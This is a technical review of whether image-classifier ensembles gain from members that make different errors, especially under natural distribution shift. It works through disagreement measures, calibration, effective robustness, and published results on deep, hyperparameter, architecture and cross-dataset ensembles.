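# Do different image models make different mistakes, and can an ensemble use the difference under natural distribution shift?

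## How ensembles use differences in error, and how robustness to shift is measured

An image classifier assigns an image a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "fox", "teapot" or "school bus". An ensemble averages the outputs of several classifiers, called its members. Practitioners have used ensembles of neural networks since the early 1990s because averaging is an easy way to improve accuracy. The improvement depends on the members failing on different images. If five networks all mistake the same fox for a coyote, their average will too. A homogeneous ensemble, usually called a deep ensemble, has members that differ only in the random seed used to start training. A heterogeneous ensemble mixes architectures, training objectives, training data or hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate).

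Classifiers lose accuracy, often a lot, when the test images come from a slightly different source than the training images. Researchers call this natural distribution shift when the difference comes from how people made or collected real images, rather than from computed noise or deliberate attacks. A heterogeneous ensemble might handle such a shift better than one good network if its members fail on different images. Experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they use different baselines for the ensemble.

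### The test sets

Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with roughly 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Accuracy is the share of images for which the model ranks the correct class first. Ordinary accuracy is measured on images collected in the same way as the training set, usually the validation set, while shifted accuracy is measured on a test set built in some other way.

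ImageNetV2 is a very mild shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure. They gathered new Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and had paid annotators filter them under the original instructions. Models still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the resulting set of 10,000 images. The same group made CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, an older benchmark of very small pictures in ten classes. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) gives one reason for choosing CIFAR-10, which is that its images came from Tiny Images, a larger collection whose finer labels help to keep the new images close to the old ones. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes but uses shrunken ImageNet pictures.

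Other test sets differ more from ImageNet. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery) of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, the standard convolutional network in this literature, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch is similar but consists of sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

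ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet images with computer-generated noise, blur, fog or compression, so it is evidence about natural shift only if robustness to these corruptions carries over to natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that it mostly does not. After they controlled for standard ImageNet accuracy, robustness to corruptions correlated with robustness on ImageNetV2 at only r = 0.24.

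Hendrycks and colleagues disputed this. Training a ResNet-50 on two kinds of artificially distorted images cut its ImageNet-R error from 63.9% to 53.2%, which shows that such training can help on real pictures. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because when Taori and colleagues tested the same kind of model, it did well on ImageNet-R but gained nothing beyond the trend on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that no distortion method helped much on shopfronts photographed in a different country. Results on corrupted images are probably some evidence about changes of texture and style but very little about the other shifts, so this report treats ImageNet-C as indirect evidence.

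### Counting the errors that two models do not share

For an image $x$ and $M$ members $f_1,\dots,f_M$, each of which returns a list of class probabilities, the ensemble's prediction is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

Some experimenters instead average logits, the raw scores a network produces before it turns them into probabilities. The choice makes no difference to most of what follows.

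Take two members with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, use the term error inconsistency for the share $e$ of test images that exactly one of the two classifies correctly. Call these the disputed images. Everything else about the overlap follows from these three numbers. Let $b$ be the share that both get right. Then $a_1 - b$ is the share that only the first gets right and $a_2 - b$ the share that only the second does. Those two shares add up to $e$, so

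$$b = \frac{a_1 + a_2 - e}{2}.$$

Adding the disputed images back gives the share that at least one member gets right, the oracle accuracy:

$$b + e = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + e}{2}.$$

This is the score of an imaginary selector that always picks the right member when there is one.

A large $e$ can mean that two models work differently, or merely that they are both bad. Two models with wholly unrelated errors would have

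$$e_{\text{ind}} = a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1),$$

and this shrinks quickly as accuracy rises. Two unrelated models that are each right 95% of the time still agree, in the sense of both being right or both wrong, on 90.5% of images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

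$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance. Since $c_{\text{obs}} = 1 - e$ and $c_{\text{exp}} = 1 - e_{\text{ind}}$, this reduces to

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{e}{e_{\text{ind}}}.$$

Kappa is zero when the two models share as many errors as expected by chance, positive when they share more, and negative when they share fewer. It reaches 1 only if the models are right on exactly the same images, which requires equal accuracy.

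In an invented example, network A is right on 800 of 1,000 images, network B is right on 760, and exactly one of them is right on 200. Both are then right on (800 + 760 − 200)/2 = 680 images, A alone on 120, B alone on 80, and neither on 120. At least one is right on 880, so oracle accuracy is 88%. If their errors were independent, we would expect exactly one to be right on 344 images, so kappa is 1 − 200/344, or about 0.42. The networks share errors considerably more often than they would by chance, but B could still correct A on 80 images.

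Now suppose that a shift lowers the two accuracies to 60% and 55% while kappa stays at 0.42. Unrelated errors would now give 490 disputed images, and the actual number rises to about 285. The increase comes entirely from the models failing more often, since they have not become any more different from each other. Any claim that members "diversify" on shifted images therefore has to account for this effect first.

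### Why confidence settles the disputed images

If both members rank the right class first, so does their average, whether it is taken over probabilities or logits. When they rank different classes first, the outcome depends on their confidence, the probability each assigns to its top class.

Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a fox as fox, coyote or dog. Network A assigns these classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Network B assigns 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, and is wrong. The averages are 0.625, 0.31 and 0.065, so the ensemble is right. On another photograph of a fox, A is narrowly right, with 0.50 for fox and 0.45 for coyote, while B assigns 0.10 to fox and 0.85 to coyote. The averages are now 0.30 and 0.65, so the ensemble is wrong even though A was right.

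The conversion rate is the share of disputed images on which the ensemble ends up right. With 680 images already safe in the invented example, the ensemble needs more than 120 of the 200 disputed ones to beat network A, a conversion rate above 60%. In general, for $a_1 \ge a_2$ and leaving aside images that neither member gets right, the ensemble beats its better member when

$$\text{conversion rate} > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a_1 - a_2}{2e}.$$

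Settling every disagreement by coin toss would convert half of them and give the ensemble 780 correct, exactly the average of its two members. A conversion rate of 75% would give 830. An ensemble therefore needs members that disagree, and each member should be more confident than its partner on the images where it is right. If one member is weak, the ensemble needs a higher conversion rate to benefit from it.

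Oracle accuracy limits any method that selects one member's answer, but it does not strictly limit averaging, which can be right where every member is wrong. Suppose that, on a photo of a fox, model A assigns fox, coyote and dog probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, and model B assigns 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. Both models are wrong, but their average puts fox first. This is rare in practice. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found it on 94 of the 7,154 images that two ResNet-50s with different seeds both got wrong.

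Since confidence carries so much weight, it matters whether the members report it on the same scale. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it classifies correctly about 80% of the images to which it assigns a top probability of 0.8. A member that overstates its confidence will win disputes that it ought to lose. The common repair is temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_k$ by one constant $T$ before the conversion to probabilities:

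$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

In this formula, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes stays the same, so the member's own accuracy doesn't change, but its influence on an average does. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that they had to adjust the temperature of every model to get the most out of their ensembles. The temperatures in their main comparison ranged from 1.70 for a vision transformer down to 0.30 for zero-shot ALIGN, an image-text model that classifies from the class names alone, without training on ImageNet. After this adjustment, an equal-weight average was at or near the best two-member mixture they could find.

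A temperature that suits ordinary images may not suit shifted ones. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the expected calibration error of single networks on ordinary images had little correlation with their expected calibration error on shifted images. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of images with similar confidence. So the ensemble member with the most weight on shifted photographs may simply be the one whose confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

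### What averaging guarantees

For some ways of scoring predictions, averaging comes with a proof that it helps. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth,

$$B(f, y) = \lVert f - \mathbf 1_y \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1_y$ has a 1 in the place of the right class $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Lower is better. Write each member's prediction as the ensemble's prediction plus a deviation, $f_i = \bar f + (f_i - \bar f)$, insert this into the score and average over the members:

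$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar f - \mathbf 1_y\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert^2.$$

The cross term has vanished because the deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last term is the variance of the members' predictions, so

$$B(\bar f, y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i B(f_i, y) - \mathrm{Var}(f_1,\dots,f_M).$$

The ensemble's score is the average member's score minus the variance. (Equation 6 of Abe and colleagues' 2022 paper prints the identity with the sign reversed, which would make averaging harmful. The inequality just before it and the last line of the paper's Appendix D have it the right way round.)

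On the first fox photograph, network A's Brier score is 0.016 and B's is 0.735, an average of 0.375. By the identity, the ensemble's score is this average minus the variance of 0.134, which gives 0.241. The ensemble does better than the average but about fifteen times worse than A alone. Over a whole test set, a two-member ensemble beats its better member only if the mean variance exceeds half the difference between the members' scores, which the identity does not guarantee.

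The same reasoning applies to other convex losses, by Jensen's inequality. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) write the ensemble's loss as the average loss of its members minus a non-negative term, the Jensen gap, which they use to measure predictive diversity. The gap is zero when all members make the same prediction. For log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class, the gap is also zero when the members agree on that probability and differ only in how they divide the rest among the wrong classes.

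Accuracy is not a convex loss, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the right class moves into first place, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 images, the wrong member were always the more confident one on the 200 disputed images. The ensemble would be right on the 680 images that both members got right, plus perhaps a few others, so its accuracy would be well below that of either member. Yet its Brier score would still be better than the members' average on every image where their predictions differ. An improvement in Brier score or log loss is therefore not evidence of an improvement in accuracy, and papers that report only accuracy or only one of these losses do not show whether the other kind of measure improved.

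### Effective robustness

Accuracy on shifted data is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because models that do better on the original data tend to do better on shifted data too. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. Under shift, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

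Their remedy is to ask how much a model's shifted accuracy exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be ordinary and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ shifted accuracy, and let $\beta$ be a trend fitted to a set of reference models. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

The reference models are "standard" networks, trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set, with no special methods to improve robustness. A model on the trend has $\rho = 0$, however accurate it is.

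Recht and colleagues published a simple version of such a trend for ImageNetV2, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{acc}_2 = 1.11 \times \mathrm{acc}_1 - 20.2.$$

ResNet-152 has an ordinary accuracy of 78.3%. The formula predicts that its accuracy under shift will be 66.7%, and the measured value is 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, because the uncertainty with 10,000 test images is about one point either way.

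A model's effective robustness depends on the shape of the fitted trend. The same straight line predicts 42.5% for AlexNet, a much older network at 56.5%, but AlexNet reaches 44.0%, an apparent bonus of 1.5 points. Taori and colleagues fit their line after a logit transformation of both accuracies, $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and fitted the data best. On that scale AlexNet's effective robustness is −0.28, so the bonus was probably an artefact of the straight line.

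The trend is very reliable on the test sets used most here. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used a closely related transformation and found that ordinary accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2, 99.5% on CIFAR-10.1 and 99.1% on CINIC-10. Changing the architecture, hyperparameters or length of training moved models along the line rather than off it. But the trend is weaker on some datasets. On a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. $\rho$ means little when the trend is this loose. No single line fits ImageNet-A either, so Taori and colleagues fitted the trend in two pieces.

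A model can also have a positive effective robustness $\rho$ when its training has lowered its shifted accuracy. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points on a set of video frames, but their shifted accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the ResNet-50s without this training. They were above the trend only because their ordinary accuracy had dropped so far. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure how much a treatment raises shifted accuracy over the untreated model, and ask for both numbers to be positive.

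### Three things to compare an ensemble with

Recht and colleagues' line has a slope of 1.11, so any gain in ordinary accuracy comes with a slightly larger gain on ImageNetV2, whatever its cause. For example, if two members at 76% form an ensemble at 78%, and all three lie exactly on the line, the ensemble's accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 2.2 points higher than its members'.

| Model (invented) | Ordinary accuracy | ImageNetV2 accuracy | Ensemble's lead on ImageNetV2 |
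|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 78.0% | 66.4% | – |
| Its best member | 76.0% | 64.2% | +2.2 points |
| Single model of equal ordinary accuracy | 78.0% | 66.4% | 0 |
| Larger single model | 80.0% | 68.6% | −2.2 points |

A paper could truthfully report from these numbers that ensembling improves accuracy under shift, that it adds no robustness, or that a bigger network would have been a better use of compute.

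Someone who already has the models and wants to know whether to average them should compare the ensemble with its best member. Comparing it with the members' average Brier score wouldn't help them decide, because the Brier identity guarantees that the ensemble beats that average whenever the members' predictions differ.

Effective robustness compares an ensemble with a single model of equal ordinary accuracy, and this comparison tests whether diversity gives any extra benefit under shift. The result is harder to interpret when members have different training data. According to Taori and colleagues, some networks trained on a billion Instagram images had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on their own, although a network trained on a different set of 300 million images had none. An ensemble that includes a robust member may be robust only because that member is. One has to compare the ensemble's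 $\rho$ with that of its most robust member before crediting the averaging.

An ensemble of four models needs roughly four times the computation of one member for every image, and a larger single network could use that same computation. Abe and colleagues make this argument against deep ensembles, though they grant that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. When the ensemble is heterogeneous, a fair comparison also requires that the single network have access to the same training data. Otherwise, a large ImageNet-only network may lose to an ensemble containing an image-text model because of the extra data rather than the averaging.

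## Ensembles trained on one dataset: different seeds, hyperparameters and architectures

The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same images, so extra training data cannot explain any gain. Deep ensembles became known for robustness between 2016 and 2019, mostly through experiments on synthetically corrupted images. Researchers then tried to improve on them by varying the hyperparameters or the architecture as well as the random seed.

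### How deep ensembles came to be thought robust

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), mainly to get networks with trustworthy confidence. Each network trains on the whole dataset, with its own random starting parameters and its own random ordering of the images. The training loss has to reward true probabilities, as log loss and the Brier score do.

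On ImageNet, they trained up to ten copies of Inception, a convolutional network:

| Members | Error on ordinary images | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The second network alone removes 1.7 points of error, and the first five members achieve almost 90% of the reduction that all ten do.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles under "dataset shift", by which they meant images from classes the networks had not been trained on. They showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures to networks trained on house numbers, and other ImageNet pictures to networks trained only on ImageNet's dogs. No answer could be right, so they measured whether the predictions became less certain, and larger ensembles did better. This is useful for detecting images from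 unfamiliar classes, but it is not evidence that an ensemble correctly classifies more images under natural shift.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, did measure accuracy under shift. They trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths). Ten-member deep ensembles competed with single networks, temperature-scaled networks and several approximate Bayesian methods. One of these was dropout, which switches off random units in a single network and averages many such predictions. The ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift on both datasets. These are the median scores over the corrupted versions, where lower is better:

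| Method | CIFAR-10, Brier score | CIFAR-10, calibration error | ImageNet, Brier score | ImageNet, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 |
| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 |

The ensemble's better Brier score was predictable from the Brier identity, so its higher accuracy is more informative. Temperature scaling did well on ordinary images and mild corruptions, but its calibration error rose sharply as the corruption grew stronger. Evidently, a temperature fitted on ordinary validation images doesn't calibrate a model well on strongly corrupted ones.

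Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensemble did better only because it had more parameters. They doubled the number of filters in their single CIFAR-10 networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium to strong corruption. The wider networks still used less computation than the ensemble, since doubling a convolutional network's width multiplies its computation by about four, and a ten-member ensemble multiplies it by ten.

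Ovadia and colleagues did not compare the ensemble with a single model of equal ordinary accuracy. Abe and colleagues later did, and found that deep ensembles followed the same trend as single models. The 80 distortions are also all synthetic, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to such corruptions is a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Ovadia and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that a deep ensemble beats one of its members on corrupted images, but only weak evidence that it does so on photographs from a new source.

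### Why separate seeds give different functions

Changing only the random seed changes a network's errors, even though the architecture, data and training procedure stay the same, and it isn't obvious why. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) set out to explain this, and why deep ensembles beat Bayesian methods that seem better founded. A Bayesian neural network averages over many plausible parameter settings, but popular approximations find one trained solution and sample settings around it.

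A model's loss landscape can be pictured as a map where each point is a setting of the parameters and the height is the training loss, so training moves downhill into a valley. Fort and colleagues hypothesize that sampling parameters around one solution stays in the same valley and yields nearly the same function each time, whereas training again from a new random initialization leads to a different valley and a different function.

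The main experiments used three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Snapshots from late in a single training run made similar predictions, while networks trained from different seeds ended with nearly orthogonal parameters and disagreed much more. Other experiments varied a finished network by moving its parameters in random directions, applying dropout, or sampling from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the last stretch of training. Some of these variants were far from the original network in parameter space but still made similar predictions.

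Earlier work had shown that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions, which suggests that the solutions may lie in one valley rather than several. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that accuracy stayed roughly constant along it while the predictions changed. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate and still make different mistakes, even when a low-loss path connects them. In a separate experiment, they varied the starting parameters and the order of the training images independently. Both made predictions differ, but the starting parameters mattered more.

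Raw disagreement would favour bad models, so they divide it by the error rate of the sampled network. They also work out how much two unrelated models would disagree. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and $C$ classes, the expected share of images with different predicted labels is

$$d = a_1(1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_1) + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

The first two terms are $e_{\text{ind}}$ from the previous section. The third covers images that both models get wrong with different answers, assuming wrong answers are spread evenly over the remaining classes. Independent seeds came closer to this limit than any of the four local sampling methods at comparable accuracy, but did not reach it. Their advantage over local sampling was larger for harder datasets and stronger networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

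The same ordering held on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Separate seeds gave the most varied predictions at every level of corruption, and the gap between them and local samples widened as the corruption grew. Some of that widening may reflect more frequent errors, because the measure used, the average divergence between the members' probabilities, isn't corrected for accuracy. The greater variety from separate seeds explains why a deep ensemble beats samples around one solution. The results don't show whether the seed is a better source of variety than the architecture or the training data, because Fort and colleagues never combined different architectures or training sets in one ensemble.

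The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still explains the success of deep ensembles this way. It describes five members as common practice, with diminishing returns beyond that, and identifies the resources they require as the main limitation.

### Training members on different samples of the data

Bagging, an older method, gives each member its own random sample of the training set. From a set of $N$ images, one draws $N$ times with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a particular image appears at least once is

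$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632,$$

where $e$ is again the base of natural logarithms. Each member thus sees only about 63% of the distinct images. With ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, that is roughly 760,000.

Bagging made the ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues worse, and they mention that another group had independently found the same. They explain that resampling the training data is a good way to get different members when a learning method always reaches the same solution from the same data. Neural networks already reach different solutions from different seeds, so they don't need resampling to differ, and it leaves each member without more than a third of the distinct training images.

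Under the Brier identity, bagging can improve the ensemble by raising the variance of the predictions, but it also makes the members' average Brier score worse. In the reported failures, the second effect was larger. It is less certain that the missing images are the whole reason. A direct test would compare a bagged network with one trained on a random 63% of the images, without repeats.

### Varying the hyperparameters

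Ensemble members can also be made to differ when each one trains on all the data. In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) varied the regularisation, which is the set of penalties and other methods that keep a network from fitting its training set too closely. For their residual networks, they varied a separate weight penalty for each of six blocks and the degree of label smoothing, which is training on slightly softened labels.

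The hyper-deep ensemble method starts by training 100 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. A greedy algorithm then builds an ensemble by repeatedly adding the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation images. Next, the method trains networks with each chosen setting from several new seeds and runs the greedy selection again on the enlarged pool. If the algorithm chooses a single setting with several seeds, the result is an ordinary deep ensemble.

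With four ResNet-20s, the results on ordinary images were as follows:

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single tuned network | 68.2% | 92.7% |
| Deep ensemble | 72.6% | 93.7% |
| Hyper-deep ensemble | 74.2% | 94.0% |

Most of the gain over a single network came from using different seeds. Also varying the hyperparameters added another 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it also raised the members' disagreement relative to the error rate by about 12%.

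Wenzel and colleagues also found that greedy selection produced a better ensemble than picking the five networks with the best individual scores. The retraining step mattered much less. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100 with LeNet, an early convolutional network, three-member ensembles reached 45.2% with retraining and 45.1% without it, when both methods trained 70 networks in total.

The hyper-deep ensemble's advantage more or less disappeared under shift. Wenzel and colleagues report that all their ensembles beat the single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with similar mean accuracies. This doesn't prove that hyperparameter variety is useless under shift, because the hyper-deep ensemble led by only 0.3 points on ordinary CIFAR-10, and a proportionate lead on corrupted images would have been hard to see.

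### Varying the architecture

Variety looks much better in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020). Zaidi, Zela and colleagues adapted architecture search, the automatic design of networks, to look for a set of networks that work well together. Their method trains a large pool of architectures (400 for the CIFAR datasets, 200 for Tiny ImageNet), then builds an ensemble from it by greedy selection.

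The simpler version fills the pool with a random sample of designs, while the other builds it by evolution. At each step, the evolutionary algorithm picks a parent from the networks that currently make the best ensemble, changes one detail of its design and trains the result. It then removes the oldest network from the set of possible parents but keeps it available for the final selection.

The main baseline was a deep ensemble of a single architecture found by random search. Each cell below gives the baseline's error, then the evolved mixture's. Both have ten members.

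| Dataset | Ordinary images | Corruption level 3 | Corruption level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% → 9.4% | 25.1% → 22.9% | 41.1% → 37.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.2% → 30.4% | 54.8% → 49.1% | 64.3% → 61.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 37.5% → 37.0% | 53.8% → 52.7% | 70.5% → 70.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the heterogeneous ensemble's lead grows from 1.4 points on ordinary images to 3.7 on the most corrupted ones, which at first sight suggests that it is more robust.

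But for the tests on corrupted images, Zaidi and colleagues also used corrupted validation images to choose the members. These images had different kinds of corruption from the test images, but they still provided information about shift that isn't used in building an ordinary ensemble. The mixture used them to choose all ten members, while the baseline used them only to choose its one architecture.

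A second experiment measured the size of this effect on a catalogue of 15,625 architectures whose performance was already known. On CIFAR-10 at corruption level 5, three copies of the architecture with the best ordinary validation loss had an error of 46.3%. Three copies of an architecture chosen on corrupted images had 37.1%, and a mixture from the simpler search had 32.5%. Two thirds of the improvement therefore came from choosing a different single architecture, without any mixing. At level 3, choosing the single architecture on corrupted images did not help (the error was 28.3%, against 27.1% for the ordinary choice), but the mixture still reached 22.0%. Mixing therefore seems to help under corruption, at least when one can choose the members on corrupted images.

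On ordinary images, where there was no such selection, the gains are small. Some deep ensembles built from published architectures beat the main baseline, and the evolved mixture beat the best deep ensemble by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on each of the other two datasets. In the catalogue experiment, three copies of the best architecture had lower error than the mixtures on ordinary CIFAR-10 (7.2% against 7.6% and 7.7%), but their error was about three points higher on CIFAR-100.

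Greedy selection alone could also have produced the gains, since it chooses the mixture's members from hundreds of networks. Zaidi and colleagues checked this on Tiny ImageNet by selecting the members of deep ensembles in the same way, from a pool of networks with one architecture and many different seeds. These ensembles improved, but their log loss was still higher than that of the mixtures at an equal training budget. Varying the architecture therefore helps beyond selection on Tiny ImageNet, although the gains in error are smallest on that dataset.

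### How similar the members remain

All these ensembles are handicapped because their models disagree only to a limited extent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) concludes that contemporary image classifiers are highly similar to one another. The paper is about overfitting to a test set, which should eventually happen when researchers keep choosing models by their score on the same images, and which similarity between models delays.

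One way to express the handicap is the dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. In the notation of the previous section, with $a_1 \ge a_2$,

$$D = \frac{e - (a_1 - a_2)}{2}.$$

Oracle accuracy is then $a_1 + D$, so $D$ is the most that a selector could gain by adding the weaker model to the stronger one. For the invented networks A and B of the previous section, with accuracies of 80% and 76%, $D$ is 8%. It would be 15.2% if their errors were independent.

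High similarity keeps $D$ small. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, two models that are 85% similar can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. If they differ by the full 15 points, the weaker model is never right where the stronger one is wrong, so $D$ is zero and a selector gains nothing from using the weaker model. If the two are equally accurate, $D$ can be at most 7.5%. Two models with 80% accuracy each and independent errors would have a $D$ of 16%.

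Zaidi and colleagues report how often pairs of ensemble members predict different labels, divided by the members' average error. Their deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, whose members differ only in their seed, scored between 0.82 and 0.95. By the formula of Fort and colleagues, unrelated models with 85% accuracy would score 1.83 on a ten-class problem, and this value changes little at similar accuracies. The ensemble members therefore disagree roughly half as often as unrelated models would.

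Mixing architectures barely changed how much the members disagreed on CIFAR-10. The two mixtures found by search scored 0.948 and 0.943 for disagreement, compared with 0.947 for a deep ensemble of one published architecture, AmoebaNet. The mixtures' members were stronger, with an average log loss of 0.49 against 0.55, which probably explains part of the mixtures' lead on that dataset. Mixing did increase disagreement on Tiny ImageNet, but the best score rose only from 0.749 to 0.772.

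However, these experiments covered a narrow range of models. Every candidate was a convolutional network from the same family of designs, trained on the same images with the same routine. Models trained on different data could well disagree more.

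## Eighty-two models compared: does different training decorrelate errors?

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested a much wider range of models. They collected 82 image classifiers, from ResNet-50s with an altered learning rate to image-text models that never trained on ImageNet, and measured how much their errors overlap with those of one standard network. They conclude that as training methods diverge, errors become less correlated and ensembles improve. Their results broadly support this, but the largest effects come from a handful of models that differ from the standard network in several ways at once. They also report ensemble accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet images.

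### Five kinds of difference

The standard network, or base model, is a ResNet-50 that learned from ImageNet's labels, with random distortions of the training images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues pair each other model with it and sort the pairs by how the training differs:

- **Reinitialization:** the same network with another random seed.
- **Hyperparameters:** a ResNet with, for example, a different learning rate, weight penalty or degree of label smoothing.
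- **Architecture:** another design trained on ImageNet's labels, such as EfficientNet (a convolutional network) or ViT (a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another).
- **Framework:** another training objective on the same images. SimCLR, for instance, first learns without labels, by recognising two distorted copies of a photograph as the same photograph.
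- **Dataset:** training on another, usually much larger collection. CLIP and ALIGN learned to match images with their accompanying text. BiT is a convolutional network that first learned from JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images.

These categories are cumulative. As Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge, a model trained on a different dataset usually also has a different architecture and hyperparameters, and often a different objective.

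A stronger partner would improve almost any ensemble, so the main comparison includes only models with an ImageNet accuracy between 74% and 78%. About fifty of the 82 qualify, including 26 hyperparameter variants and 17 architectures but only two models in the framework category and four in the dataset category. Each ensemble averages two models' logits with equal weight after temperature scaling.

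### How much the errors overlap

The paper gives the base model's accuracy as 76.5% in some places and 76.2% in others. The last three columns below come from the formulas for two members and assume 76.2%. Using 76.5% instead would change each kappa by at most 0.01 and each conversion rate by at most two points.

| Partner of the base ResNet-50 | Category | Own accuracy | Error inconsistency | Ensemble accuracy | Kappa | Conversion rate | Oracle accuracy |
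|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new seed | Reinitialization | 76.2% | 8.5% | 77.3% | 0.77 | 63% | 80.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Architecture | 76.9% | 11.4% | 78.7% | 0.68 | 69% | 82.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 74.6% | 14.7% | 78.9% | 0.60 | 74% | 82.7% |
| SimCLR | Framework | 75.6% | 12.8% | 78.4% | 0.65 | 69% | 82.3% |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet-21k | Dataset | 77.9% | 12.5% | 79.7% | 0.65 | 72% | 83.3% |
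| CLIP-S | Dataset | 75.7% | 16.9% | 80.4% | 0.54 | 77% | 84.4% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset | 75.5% | 23.0% | 83.4% | 0.37 | 83% | 87.3% |

The conversion rates are slightly too high because they count the ensemble's rare successes on images that both members get wrong as successes on disputed images.

Ensembling the base model with a copy trained from a new seed raises accuracy by about one point. Ensembling it with zero-shot ALIGN raises accuracy by about seven, even though ALIGN is slightly less accurate than the reseeded copy. The single-dataset ensembles in the previous section gave no reason to expect such a large gain from two models of ordinary strength.

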